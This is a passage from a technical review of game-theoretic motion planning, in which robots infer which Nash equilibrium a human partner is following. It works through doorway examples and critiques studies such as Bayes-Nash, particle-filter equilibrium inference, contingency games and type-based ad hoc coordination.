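The table always has at least one pure equilibrium. If the robot takes its shortest path, and the person takes the shortest path that avoids the robot's or stays still if there isn't one, neither can do better by changing plan alone. This argument holds only if staying still has a high but finite cost, which the published definition doesn't give. If staying still were infinitely costly, as a collision is, a collision could count as an equilibrium, because neither the robot nor the person would gain by stopping.

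The table grows to 512 combinations for three agents and 4,096 for four. Bansal and colleagues argue that this may not matter much in practice, because even on a highway only a few nearby cars influence each other.

### The norm term

Bansal and colleagues represent a norm as a probability distribution over equilibria, which an expert can write down or a program can learn from data. For the two arms they wrote it down:

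norm probability of an equilibrium ∝ e^(−λₙ × the lowest cost that either arm pays in it)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λₙ sets how strongly the norm counts. The arm that goes first has nothing in its way, so it normally has the lowest cost. The norm therefore favours the arm with the shorter free path. If the robot needs 2.0 seconds and the person 1.8, the lowest cost is 2.0 when the robot goes first and 1.8 when the person does, so the norm favours the person.

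The formula ignores how long the other player has to wait. In one equilibrium, the two players might finish after 1.8 and 10 seconds, and in another after 2.0 and 2.5. In the second, one player finishes 0.2 seconds later and the other 7.5 seconds earlier. Both are Pareto-optimal, so the planner keeps both, and the norm selects the first. Many people in the equity experiments would probably have chosen the second.

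### Learning a preference from movement

Some people ignore the norm. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an aggressive driver who crosses an intersection first and expects everyone else to adapt. The second term is meant to detect such preferences. It starts with equal probabilities for all equilibria, and then compares the movement so far with each equilibrium that the planner found at the start:

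history probability of a starting equilibrium ∝ e^(−λₐ × distance)

The distance is between the arms' actual states and the states they would have had at the same moments if both had followed that equilibrium. Bansal and colleagues set λₐ to 10.

Each time the robot replans, it has to choose among new equilibria. It can't apply this formula to them directly, because they all begin where the arms are now and past movement doesn't distinguish between them. Bansal and colleagues connect the old equilibria to the new ones through a hidden "personality" with two possible values. One value covers all equilibria in which the robot's cost is lower than the person's, and the other covers all those in which the person's is lower. They assume that the personality stays the same throughout an encounter.

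With θ for the personality, *H* for the movement so far, *a*⁰ for a starting equilibrium and *a*ᵗ for a current one, the update has two steps:

p(θ | *H*) = sum over all *a*⁰ of p(*a*⁰ | *H*) × p(θ | *a*⁰)

p(*a*ᵗ | *H*) = sum over both θ of p(θ | *H*) × p(*a*ᵗ | θ)

Each equilibrium belongs to one personality, so p(θ | *a*⁰) is either 1 or 0. The first step therefore adds up the probabilities of the starting equilibria for each personality. The second step divides each personality's total equally among its current equilibria.

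Suppose the planner at the doorway starts with two equilibria, robot-first and person-first. The person slows down a little, and the movement so far is closer to robot-first than to person-first by a distance of 0.13. The odds for robot-first are then e^(10 × 0.13) = e^1.3, or about 3.7 to 1, so the personality that favours the robot gets a probability of 79%. If the planner again finds one equilibrium of each kind, robot-first is assigned all of that 79%.

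### Multiplying the two terms

Suppose also that the norm favours person-first by odds of e to 1, because the person is slightly nearer the door. The robot multiplies the two probabilities for each equilibrium and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

| | Robot goes first | Person goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 27% | 73% |
| History | 79% | 21% |
| Product | 0.211 | 0.157 |
| Product, rescaled | 57% | 43% |

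The history outweighs the norm by e^0.3, or 1.35 to 1, so robot-first is the more probable equilibrium. Bayes-Nash picks the most probable equilibrium, so the robot goes. With the doorway payoffs this is a bad decision, because going is worth about −2.5 on average and waiting about 0.85. The robot should go only if robot-first is more than 80% probable. To pass that threshold against this norm, the history would have to favour robot-first by about 11 to 1.

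The expected-payoff rule is hard to use here because the penalty for a collision is infinite. If the robot gave person-first even a 1% chance, every path that could hit the person in that equilibrium would have an infinite average penalty. The robot could then use only plans that are safe in every equilibrium it considers possible, so it would often just wait. Choosing one equilibrium and ignoring the rest avoids this, but the robot then treats a 43% chance of a collision like a 1% chance. With a large but finite penalty, the robot could weigh the two risks.

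Frequent replanning reduces the problem, since a robot that wrongly starts to go can still stop a moment later. How much this helps depends on whether the person meanwhile gives way, speeds up or also stops.

### How strongly does the norm count?

The example assumed that norm and history have similar strength. Bansal and colleagues set the norm parameter λₙ to 50, which makes the norm very strong if costs are in seconds. They don't state the unit, but they define cost as the duration of a movement and give the simulator's time step in seconds. On that reading:

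| Difference between the two free paths | Odds from the norm | Difference in distance needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 2.7 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 seconds | 148 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 seconds | 72 billion to 1 | 2.5 |

So the odds in the doorway example correspond to a lead of a fiftieth of a second. If the person is half a second nearer, the norm is almost a fixed rule until the history contains a lot of evidence against it.

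How fast that evidence builds up depends on the unit of distance, which is also unstated. The planner describes movements by joint positions and velocities. If it measures angles in radians, and one arm is half a radian away from a planned path in each of ten readings, the total distance is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. That gives an exponent of 16, enough to cancel a lead of about a third of a second. The history can therefore outweigh the norm, but it has almost no effect in the first moments of an encounter, when the robot has to decide whether to set off.

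To save computing time, the planner also used a coarse time step of 0.8 seconds when it filled in the cost table. If it counts durations in whole steps, two paths either take equally long or differ by at least 0.8 seconds. The norm then gives both paths equal odds in the first case, and odds of at least e^40 to 1 for the shorter path in the second. Rescaling the cost would change the odds again. If durations were divided by a maximum of 20 seconds, for instance, a lead of half a second would give odds of only 3.5 to 1. A parameter of 50 therefore can't be reused on another robot unless it is known how the cost was measured.

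The norm may also dominate because Bayes-Nash recalculates it from the current positions every time it replans. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the robot would fix the norm as a prior before seeing anything, then update it using the person's movement. If the person moves forward for half a second while the robot stands still, the person's remaining path gets half a second shorter, which shifts the norm's odds by a factor of e^25 towards person-first. The same movement also counts in the history term, so the robot uses this evidence twice.

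### What the history term can miss

As published, the distance covers the movements of both arms, so the robot can treat its own decision to go as evidence that going was right. Suppose both players set off towards the door. The robot-first prediction is correct for the robot and off by 0.3 for the person, and the person-first prediction is the reverse. The distances are equal, so the history favours neither equilibrium, although the person has clearly not waited. If the distance covered only the person's movement, the odds for person-first would be e^3, or about 20 to 1.

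The two personalities don't always match who goes first. Suppose the robot's path takes 2 seconds and the person's takes 6. If the robot goes first, it finishes after 2 seconds and the person after 7. If the person goes first, the robot waits for 3 seconds and finishes after 5, and the person finishes after 6. The robot's cost is lower than the person's in both equilibria, so both belong to the same personality, and the history term gives them equal probabilities whatever the person does. Defining the personalities by who passes through the shared space first would avoid this.

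Near-duplicate equilibria cause a smaller problem. If three of the four starting equilibria are robot-first and the person's movement fits all four equally well, the personality that favours the robot gets a probability of 75%. If the planner finds the same three-to-one mix again, the second step divides the 75% among the three robot-first equilibria and the error cancels. But the planner samples its paths at random, so it may next find one equilibrium of each kind. Robot-first then has a 75% probability even though the person has given no sign of waiting.

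### Tests with simulated people

Bansal and colleagues compared Bayes-Nash with three simpler robots:

- The Defensive robot reasons like the defensive person at the door. It picks the plan with the least costly worst case, so it often waits for the person to finish.
- The Selfish-Nash robot picks the equilibrium with the lowest cost to itself.
- The Norm-Nash robot picks the equilibrium that the norm favours most and ignores the history term.

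In the first study, the partner was a simulated person who behaved in one of these same three ways. Bansal and colleagues ran 30 trials with objects in random places. They measured how long the task took and counted safety stops, in which the simulator stopped the arms just before they collided.

The Defensive robot had the fewest safety stops and took the longest, while the Selfish-Nash robot was much faster and had the most stops. Norm-Nash and Bayes-Nash were about as fast as Selfish-Nash, with Bayes-Nash slightly ahead, and both were much safer. Bayes-Nash had fewer stops than Norm-Nash. Since these two robots differ only in the history term, the reduction in stops is the best evidence in the paper that learning a partner's preference helps.

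However, the partners were unusually well suited to this inference. Two of the three kinds chose from the same sort of equilibria that the robot was computing, with the same costs, and each kept one strategy throughout. The test shows that the inference can work when its assumptions are close to true.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that Bayes-Nash had "less than half the number of collisions" of the best baseline and was also faster. But the Defensive robot, the safest baseline, had fewer safety stops than Bayes-Nash. The claim can only be true of one of the other two baselines, and a caption in the paper makes this clear by calling Bayes-Nash safer than "all the non-defensive baselines". The count was also of averted collisions, not actual ones.

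### Tests with pairs of people

The second study was a pilot with four participants, who controlled simulated arms with gamepads. One person played naturally throughout. The partner played three trials, first naturally and then following instructions to be selfish or defensive. The first person didn't know about these instructions, and they were not allowed to talk.

Pairs took about the same total time whether the partner was selfish or defensive. The defensive partners themselves took much longer than the selfish ones, and the selfish ones caused more safety stops, though far fewer than in the simulations. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired Bayes-Nash with simulated selfish and defensive partners, and concluded that the robot adapts much as a person does.

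That is weak support. Against almost any opponent, a partner who hangs back will finish later than one who pushes ahead, so part of the pattern follows from the instructions. The human half of the comparison also has at most 12 trials, since there were four participants and three trials per partner.

### Tests with people and robots

In the third study, six people from a university campus each did six trials with the Defensive robot, six with Selfish-Nash and six with Bayes-Nash, in varying order. They knew that the robots might differ but not how. Before the study, Bansal and colleagues predicted that Bayes-Nash would have significantly fewer collisions than Selfish-Nash and that it would finish the task faster than the Defensive robot.

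The second hypothesis fits the data. The Defensive robot let the person finish soonest but was the slowest over the whole task, taking 36.2% more time than Selfish-Nash. Bayes-Nash was about as fast as Selfish-Nash and as two people acting naturally.

The first hypothesis failed. **With real people, Bayes-Nash had more safety stops than any other robot.** Selfish-Nash and the Defensive robot had similarly few stops, and two people acting naturally had the fewest. Bansal and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had too few participants, so the result against their method and the one in its favour are both uncertain.

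Bansal and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that people learned how the simpler robots behave. Safety stops became rarer over the trials with the Defensive and Selfish-Nash robots, whose behaviour hardly varies. With Bayes-Nash, stops became more common at first and then levelled off, perhaps because it is harder to get used to a robot that keeps adapting. The other explanation is that the robot could act faster than a person with a gamepad, even though the arms had the same maximum velocity, so people facing Selfish-Nash may have realized that it was easier to let it finish. Bansal and colleagues say further experiments are needed to separate these explanations. They also doubt that people would want a robot that gets its way by never giving in.

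The method's design suggests other possible causes. The robot goes at a probability of 57% just as it does at 99%, and it counts its own movement as evidence. It also assumes that the person's personality is constant, but the people in this study were adjusting to the robot. If both players give way and each then notices the other waiting, they can set off at the same time. The published results aren't enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed.

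The study provides limited evidence about the benefit of learning. It left out Norm-Nash, so it doesn't show whether real people did better or worse with the history term than they would have with the norm alone. Also, safety stops carried no time penalty, which makes a bold robot look faster than it would be if it had to recover from each near miss.

The abstract's claim that Bayes-Nash "performs similar to human-human parallel play interactions" is true of completion time but not of safety stops, where people playing with each other did best and Bayes-Nash did worst.

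### Later work

The original team continued the project. *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a project page by co-author Jin Xu, lists a workshop paper from 2021 and a journal version from 2022. It says the method can significantly reduce collisions but omits that the reduction came from trials with simulated people. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Shray Bansal* (2023) describes the lead author's later work, in which he trained a varied set of policies with the help of deliberately imperfect partners and used Nash equilibria to coordinate in a cooperative cooking task.

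*MultiNash-PF* (2024) applies a similar idea to continuous paths. When a robot and a person swap places, the robot computes both ways of passing and picks the one closer to the person's actual path. In the paper's example, both are almost equally close at first, so the robot can't tell until later which one the person is taking. A norm would be most useful in that early phase.

There is now much more data on whether people actually follow a norm like "shortest path first". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play a crossing game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every change of speed. The first to cross gets 50 more. In a collision, both players lose all their points and receive a further penalty, which is 100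 points for the vehicle's player and 150 for the pedestrian's.

In 3,456 encounters between people, the order of crossing shifted with the starting positions and speeds, as the norm predicts. But the vehicle was more likely to go first even when neither player had a head start. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrian's larger penalty. If they are right, people let the player with less to lose go first, which is the equilibrium that risk dominance selected at the doorway when a collision was worse for the person. The players knew which of them was the car, though, so habits from real roads could also explain the result. Either way, a norm based only on path length would predict these people's behavior less well than one that also accounts for who they are facing.

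Yang and colleagues then gave an artificial agent explicit principles drawn from these encounters. In live play with people, the agent scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people did. Because the agent doesn't choose among computed equilibria, this result supports building norms into a robot more than it supports the formula in Bayes-Nash.

One principle is that the outcome should become predictable early. In the best encounters it was soon clear who would go first, but in those that ended in a collision it wasn't clear until late. A robot that switches equilibrium whenever its estimate crosses 50% can easily prolong the uncertainty about who will go first.

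## How is the partner's equilibrium inferred when movement is continuous?

The norm-based planner for the two arms worked from a table with eight plans per player, but continuous movement allows too many plans to list. A robot that chooses every tenth of a second whether to slow down, keep its speed or speed up has 3¹⁰⁰ possible plans for the next ten seconds, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, even without steering. A planner can sample a handful of paths, but "equilibrium" then means only that neither player prefers another path from the sample. A person who is free to walk anywhere can usually do slightly better with a path outside the sample.

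### Local equilibria

Planners for continuous movement usually use a weaker condition, the local Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by making a *small* change to their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Peters and colleagues work with local equilibria because ordinary ones, which they call global, are generally intractable to find. In their game, a strategy is a rule that gives a player's steering and acceleration for every moment and every arrangement of the players. Each player tries to minimize a cost that rises with effort, speed, closeness to others, and the distance left to the player's goal after ten seconds.

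Their solver starts from some initial strategies for all players and improves them in a loop:

1. It simulates the paths that the current strategies produce.
2. Near those paths, it replaces the game with a simpler one, in which movement responds linearly to the controls and costs are quadratic. Such games have an exact solution.
3. It uses that solution to update the strategies and repeats until they stop changing.

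Strictly speaking, the result is an equilibrium of the last simplified game, so Peters and colleagues call it an approximate local equilibrium. No theorem guarantees that one exists, although the solver found one in all their experiments.

A local equilibrium may not be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with one robot behind another in a narrow passage. A local solver that starts with the rear robot staying behind also finishes there, because it tries only small changes and a slight swerve doesn't get the robot past. The paper's planner compares whole manoeuvres and finds an equilibrium in which the rear robot overtakes. If the rear robot would gain by pulling out fully while the front one carries on as before, staying behind is only a local equilibrium.

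Which local equilibrium the solver finds therefore depends heavily on the starting point. This makes the best equilibrium harder to find, but it helps a robot identify the equilibria that different people might expect.

### From random starts to a belief about people

Peters and colleagues run the solver from many random starts and then let the people's movement show which result fits. The robot works as follows:

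1. It draws a number of random starting strategies, 50 in the three-player tests. Each one sends every player along an S-shaped path with a random turn rate and acceleration.
2. It solves the game from each start. The same start always leads to the same result, so a start can stand for an equilibrium. Each one is called a particle, after particle filtering, a standard way to track something hidden with many weighted guesses. Every particle begins with a weight of 1.
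3. Every tenth of a second, it solves the game again for each particle, beginning from that particle's previous solution to save time. It then predicts where everyone should be one step later.
4. It multiplies each particle's weight by how well the prediction matches what the people actually did, using a bell curve centred on the prediction.
5. It merges particles whose paths have become the same and combines their weights.
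6. It plays its own part in the equilibrium with the highest weight.

At the doorway, suppose that the robot has two candidates left and gives 70% to the one in which it goes first. If that candidate is right, the person should be slowing down and still be 1 metre from the door. If the person is going first, they should be 0.8 metres away. The robot sees them at 0.85 metres. With a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the update is:

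| | Robot goes first | Person goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 70% | 30% |
| Prediction error | 0.15 m | 0.05 m |
| Match, e^(−error² ÷ 0.02) | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Belief × match | 0.227 | 0.265 |
| Belief after | 46% | 54% |

The observation favours the person-first equilibrium by a ratio of e to 1, which is enough to make it the more probable one. Since the robot follows the most-probable-equilibrium rule, it switches from going to waiting. With the doorway payoffs, it should have been waiting already, because going is worthwhile only when the probability of the robot-first equilibrium is above 80%.

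Peters and colleagues avoid a weakness of the norm-based method, in which the robot's own movement counted as evidence about the person. Their robot predicts its own movement from the controls it actually applied, and uses the candidate strategies only to predict the people's movement. The predicted position of the robot is therefore the same under every candidate, so only the people's movement changes the weights.

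In practice, the updates are much smaller than in this example because each prediction starts from the last observed positions and covers only a tenth of a second. Suppose the person keeps walking at 1 metre per second, while the robot-first candidate predicts that they will brake at 2 metres per second squared. After one time step, the predicted speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second and the predicted positions by a centimetre. Peters and colleagues set the noise of the bell curve to 0.1. If that is a variance and the units are metres and seconds, each step multiplies the odds for person-first by about 1.22, so the robot needs seven steps, or 0.7 seconds, to go from even odds to 4 to 1.

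Evidence that has built up slowly also takes time to reverse. If the person walks on like this for three seconds, the odds reach about 400 to 1. If they then change their mind, they must give way for roughly another three seconds before the robot's estimate puts both equilibria at equal odds. Peters and colleagues recognise that people may switch, and suggest extensions of the filter to allow for it.

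The random starts also affect what the robot believes before anyone moves. If merging adds up the weights and 35 of the 50 starts lead to the same equilibrium, that equilibrium begins with 70% of the probability. This is the same overcounting as with near-duplicate paths at the doorway. The robot also can't infer an equilibrium that none of its starts lead to, even if everyone else is following it.

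Peters and colleagues give two reasons for using only the most probable equilibrium. Evaluating every possible control against every strategy the others might follow is hard in the time available. Averaging the strategies would be quick, but the average usually isn't something a person would do. For example, averaging a path that passes the robot on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a path straight into the robot. They plan to try a method closer to the expected-payoff rule.

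### How well the inference works in simulation

When two players' paths cross, Peters and colleagues find two kinds of local equilibrium, which differ in who passes first. The player who passes first has a slightly lower cost, so the choice between the equilibria resembles the doorway game.

With three players there are eight kinds of equilibrium. In two of them, all the players circle the middle at almost constant speed, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, the players cross the middle one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order. The circular equilibria have the lowest costs for every player.

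In a test of prediction alone, the robot watched 100 simulated encounters without taking part. A second robot also recalculated after every observation, but predicted from a randomly chosen equilibrium instead of inferring one. Both predicted the first moments and the end well, because they knew everyone's current position and goal. In between, when the players sort out who passes where, the robot that inferred the equilibrium had a much smaller error.

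In another 100 runs, the robot was one of the three players. All three had lower costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it chose one at random and kept to it. The people benefited because a robot that follows a different equilibrium gets in their way. Costs also fell with five players and 150 particles. The robot's own cost fell by more than it had with three players, because a random choice is less likely to be compatible when there are more equilibria.

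Computation time limits how many particles and players the method can handle. With three players, one particle takes just under 2 milliseconds to update, so 50 particles take about a tenth of a second, which is the time between observations. With five players, a step with all 150 particles took 19.7 seconds. The average step took 3.2 seconds because many particles merge or drop out, but that is still about 32 times the interval between observations. Peters and colleagues used a single processing thread and expect the method to run much faster with particles updated in parallel.

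A bigger reservation is that **the people in these tests were simulated.** The program picked an equilibrium at random and had every simulated person follow it. These simulated people had the same goals and costs that the robot assumed, so one of the robot's candidate equilibria was likely to be close to the one they followed. The robot that chose at random is also an easy baseline to beat.

The method also assumes that the people agree among themselves. Peters and colleagues justify this by arguing that people can communicate through subtle cues that robots have trouble picking up. That may be reasonable for two friends who walk together, but strangers in coordination experiments often fail to agree. If one person starts to circle clockwise while another expects to cross first, none of the robot's candidates describes what is happening, and the most probable one may predict both people's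 movements poorly.

### Finding the equilibria with fewer starts

Random starts are wasteful because many lead to the same equilibrium. *MultiNash-PF* reduces the waste by turning the game into a single minimisation problem.

This is possible because the game is a potential game. In such a game, whenever only one player changes plan, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. In *MultiNash-PF*, each player's cost depends only on their own path and effort, and all players share the constraint of avoiding collisions, so the sum of their costs works as the potential. If no small change to the joint paths lowers the sum, no player can lower their own cost with a small change, so the paths form a local equilibrium. However, a search for minima can miss some equilibria, because the players may be in one that they could improve only by changing their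 paths together.

Whereas Peters and colleagues use particles to track what people are doing, *MultiNash-PF* uses them to explore possible paths before anyone moves. Each particle is a complete path for both players. The filter treats the straight lines to the players' goals and the absence of collisions as if they were measurements, so the particles gather around joint paths that stay near those lines and avoid collisions. The program then groups similar paths, averages each group and passes each average to a standard optimiser, which refines it into an equilibrium.

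In the main simulation, two players swap places with a round obstacle between them. There are six equilibria: two in which the players pass on opposite sides of the obstacle, and four in which they use the same side and one lets the other through. The results over 100 runs were:

| | Random starts | *MultiNash-PF* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser runs needed to find all six | 18.64 on average | 6 |
| Computing time | 6.71 s on average | 3.36 s on average |

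If every random start were equally likely to lead to any of the six equilibria, finding them all would take 14.7 runs on average. The higher figure suggests that some equilibria are harder to reach than others, or that some starts lead to none of them. The random search could also stop as soon as it had found all six, an advantage that a robot in a new place would lack.

A search that takes over three seconds is too slow to repeat while someone approaches. In the test where a real robot and a person swapped places, the robot therefore computed the two ways of passing in advance. It compared the person's path with each and committed to the closer one only when the two distances differed by more than a set threshold. Such a threshold makes the robot less likely to commit when it is only 51% sure, but it doesn't depend on how bad each mistake would be.

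The robot had no collisions in ten trials. This is encouraging, but a robot that collided in a quarter of encounters would still avoid any collision in ten trials about 6% of the time. The experimenters also asked the person to keep left or right at random. The test therefore shows that the robot can recognise which side a person has chosen, but not how it copes with somebody who is waiting to see what the robot will do.

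### Keeping several plans open

The robot has to act before it knows which equilibrium the person is following. In a contingency game, it plans for this by making a separate plan for each hypothesis about the others. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) defines these plans as having identical robot controls up to a "branching time". The robot chooses these shared controls to minimise its average cost over the hypotheses. After the branching time, each plan proceeds as if the robot knew which hypothesis was true.

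In the doorway example, the robot again has a 70% belief that the person expects it to go first. Going now has an expected payoff of −0.9, and waiting has one of 0.6. The robot could instead creep forward for a second, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, and then go or wait depending on what the person does. If the person's intention is clear by then, the robot gets 2.5 in 70% of cases and 1.5 in the rest, an average of 2.2.

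That average holds only if the robot reads every person correctly at the branching time. If it misreads one person in ten, creeping forward is worth 1.63. If it misreads three in ten, the value falls to 0.49, less than the value of waiting from the start. Most of the loss comes from collisions with people the robot wrongly expected to wait.

The branching time is therefore the critical setting. If it is too early, the robot plans to commit before it knows enough, and if it is too late, the robot stays cautious for longer than necessary. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) estimates it with a rule of thumb. This rule beat the methods it was compared with, but an "oracle" for the branching time did even better.

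When several people are present, one person's intention can become clear well before another's, so there may be no single right branching time. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows a separate branching time for each person, which raised the share of successful interactions in its tests from 66% to 94%.

The hypotheses in these games are usually about what the others want, such as which lane a driver is aiming for, rather than which of several equilibria they expect. The same structure could hold one plan per equilibrium if the robot has already found the equilibria. The 2023 method needs a fixed set of hypotheses from the start, and the computation it requires grows steeply as players and hypotheses are added.

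Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, reduced the computing cost by showing that a contingency game can also be a potential game. This requires that closeness be equally costly to both of the players involved, which is plausible for two similar cars but less so for a car and a pedestrian. Their solver then minimises one function and splits the work among parallel processes. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the robot was unsure of the lane and speed that the car ahead would choose, and all of its plans shared the first half second. The computing times were:

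| Hypotheses | Original method | Potential-game version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.275 s | 0.006 s |
| 6 | 0.491 s | 0.014 s |
| 10 | 22.771 s | 0.059 s |

The shared first part of the plans shifted away from the lane the other car was more likely to take, and the robot kept a plan ready in case this guess was wrong. Like other potential-game methods, this one finds local minima. If two equilibria are possible even when everyone's intentions are known, the solver will return one of them regardless of which one the other driver expects.

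### Guessing against averaging

Huang and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on the choice between the most probable hypothesis and the average over all of them. One planner assumed that the other cars had their most likely intentions. The other, which followed a single plan without branches, minimised its average cost over all the intentions they might have. Both came in two versions, one that kept its initial beliefs and one that updated them as the cars moved. In 500 simulations of each scenario, the average closest distance to another car was as follows:

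| | Intersection | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely intention, fixed belief | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
| Average over intentions, fixed belief | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
| Most likely intention, updated belief | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
| Average over intentions, updated belief | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

Averaging kept the car further from the others in every comparison. But updating helped the simpler planner, reducing the difference between the two planners from 44 centimetres to 8 at the intersection and from 23 to 12 in merging. This supports the idea that frequent inference can make up for some of the weakness of the most-probable-equilibrium rule. With averaging, the car also strayed slightly further from its intended path when merging.

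Average distances can also hide the cases that matter most. In one example at the intersection, the planner with a fixed belief assigned a 51% probability to each of two other cars slowing down. It tried to pass in front of both and collided when neither slowed down. The averaging planner got through safely from the same starting point.

The results are about intentions, so they don't measure how well either rule works when one game has several equilibria. The simulated drivers also knew everyone's intentions, including the robot's. Huang and colleagues later ran the averaging planner on small real vehicles, but these interacted only with other robots.

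### What happens when robots follow different equilibria

The simulations by Peters and colleagues suggest that everyone does worse when one robot follows the wrong equilibrium. Engle and colleagues tested what happens when every robot follows its own equilibrium.

Their planner normally prevents this by letting the designer choose. It searches for the global equilibrium that minimises an overall cost, such as a weighted sum of the robots' costs. At a simulated junction with two robots, one crosses first if its weight is at least half, and the other crosses first if that weight is lower. Robots that share an overall cost generally reach the same equilibrium.

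In the mismatch experiment, robots followed paths from different equilibria without observing each other, and most of the tested cases ended in a collision. This was to be expected, since each path was safe only if the other robots followed paths from the same equilibrium.

Engle and colleagues then let the robots react. At every step, each robot observed the others' new positions, computed the equilibrium with the lowest cost for itself, and carried out that equilibrium's next step. **Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision**, including the highway merge and the overtaking manoeuvre on a two-lane road. The exceptions were simple cases, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack. The results are described only as a majority and as almost all, without counts, so they don't provide a collision rate to apply elsewhere.

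Still, the second experiment shows why fast replanning isn't enough. The robots updated their information about where the others were, but never about which equilibrium the others were following. At the doorway, such a robot would see the person step forward and again conclude that its own best equilibrium is the one in which the person stops. It would keep expecting the person to stop until it was too late to brake. A robot that compared its predictions with the person's movement would notice the error after a few steps.

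Real people would probably avoid some of these collisions, because they can brake or swerve when another driver unexpectedly fails to give way. Engle and colleagues still suggest that mismatched equilibria could explain some human accidents. According to official figures they cite, a driver's failure to judge another's path or speed contributes to at least 13% of accidents in the United States and 11% of fatal ones in the United Kingdom. Those figures are at best an upper limit on the share caused by mismatched equilibria, since they also include drivers who misjudged how fast a car was approaching.

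## What if the partner is not playing any equilibrium?

The planners in the last two sections select the equilibrium that best fits a person's movement, but some people fit none of them. Someone reading a phone may walk through the door without noticing the robot. Someone else may go first one day and wait the next, whatever the robot does. A robot that considers only equilibria will still match these people to an equilibrium and predict their movements badly.

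### Harsanyi's types

In 1967 John Harsanyi proposed a way to model players who don't know everything about each other. Each player has a type, which determines their payoffs and how they choose actions. The types are drawn at random from a probability distribution, and each player learns only their own. Harsanyi assumed that the possible types and their probabilities are common knowledge, so the players are unsure only about which types were drawn. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given how the other players' types behave.

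Suppose some people at the door hate a robot cutting in so much that they always go, while everyone else has the usual payoffs. If 10% of people are like this, there are still two pure equilibria. In one, the robot goes and ordinary people wait, which gives the robot an average payoff of 1.7 because it collides with one person in ten. In the other, the robot waits and everyone goes. But if 30% of people are like this, the robot has to wait, because the chance of meeting someone who goes is above its threshold of 20%. Ordinary people know this and go too, so only one equilibrium is left.

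That argument works only if ordinary people know the 30% figure and know that the robot knows it. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) reports, citing a conversation with Selten, that Harsanyi's idea was controversial at first because it assumed that players know the true distribution of types in advance.

### Planning with a list of guesses

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, keep the types but drop the common knowledge. Their method, which they first published in 2013, is for an agent that has to work with others it has never met and has no agreement with. It has four steps:

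1. The designer writes a list of types. Each type is a small program that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It can follow an equilibrium, learn, imitate or act at random.
2. The agent starts with a probability for each type.
3. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that this type gave to the action. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.
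4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff over all types. It looks several moves ahead, so it can take into account what an action might teach it about the partner.

Step 4 is the expected-payoff rule, extended to partners who may not be playing an equilibrium.

Suppose the robot meets the same person at the door every day and considers three types of person: one who always goes, one who always waits, and a distracted one who goes half the time. If all three are equally likely at first, the person goes with probability 50%, so the robot waits. If the person also waits, the robot rules out the first type and gives 67% to the type who always waits and 33% to the distracted type. The chance that the person goes next time is now 17%, just low enough for the robot to go.

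### What the method guarantees

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner's true type is on the list, that type never changes, and the agent starts by giving every type on the list a nonzero probability. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer.

An agent can make correct predictions without ever learning the partner's type. Suppose two people take turns with a robot as long as it does the same. If the robot goes out of turn, one of them has a 10% chance of taking offence and the other a 50% chance, and an offended person always goes first from then on. A robot that never goes out of turn will predict both people perfectly but never learn which one it is playing with. If it does go out of turn and the person takes offence, the odds are only 5 to 1 that this is the more easily offended person. Nothing the person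 does later will change those odds, because both people behave the same way once offended.

The condition that types don't change also matters. If a person switches at random between always going and always waiting, each action rules out one of the two types for good, and soon both have a probability of zero. Adding the probabilities from each encounter instead of multiplying them avoids this, but can give the wrong answer when the type is fixed. Suppose the person always waits, and the list contains only "always waits" and "goes half the time". The sum for the first type is always twice the sum for the second, so the robot predicts a 17% chance of going no matter how many times the person waits.

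Even when the agent learns the right type quickly, its initial probabilities can have lasting effects. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting them in 78 small games. The agent often identified its partner within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. The initial probabilities could still affect its payoffs much later, because its early actions had influenced partners who were also adapting. For example, a robot that starts out suspicious will wait at the door for the first few days, and the person may then get used to going first, as the robot suspected.

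### When the true type is missing

Suppose the person goes on Monday, waits on Tuesday and keeps alternating, and the robot considers only the three types from before. On Monday the robot waits and gets 2. On Tuesday it puts the chance that the person goes at 83%, so it waits again. The person also waits, and the robot gets 0. The robot has now seen the person both go and wait, so it is 100% sure that the person is distracted. From then on it predicts a 50% chance of going every day and always waits, for an average payoff of 1. If its list also included a type that alternates, it could average 2.5.

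The 100% is misleading because the probabilities only compare the types on the list with each other, and would add up to 100% however badly they all fitted. But a distracted person would alternate perfectly for ten days only about once in 500 times, so a check for patterns would soon show that this type doesn't fit. Albrecht and colleagues propose an automated statistical test that runs during the interaction, and report that it is accurate and needs little computation. Such a test can show that the robot's list is wrong, but the robot still has to find a better type.

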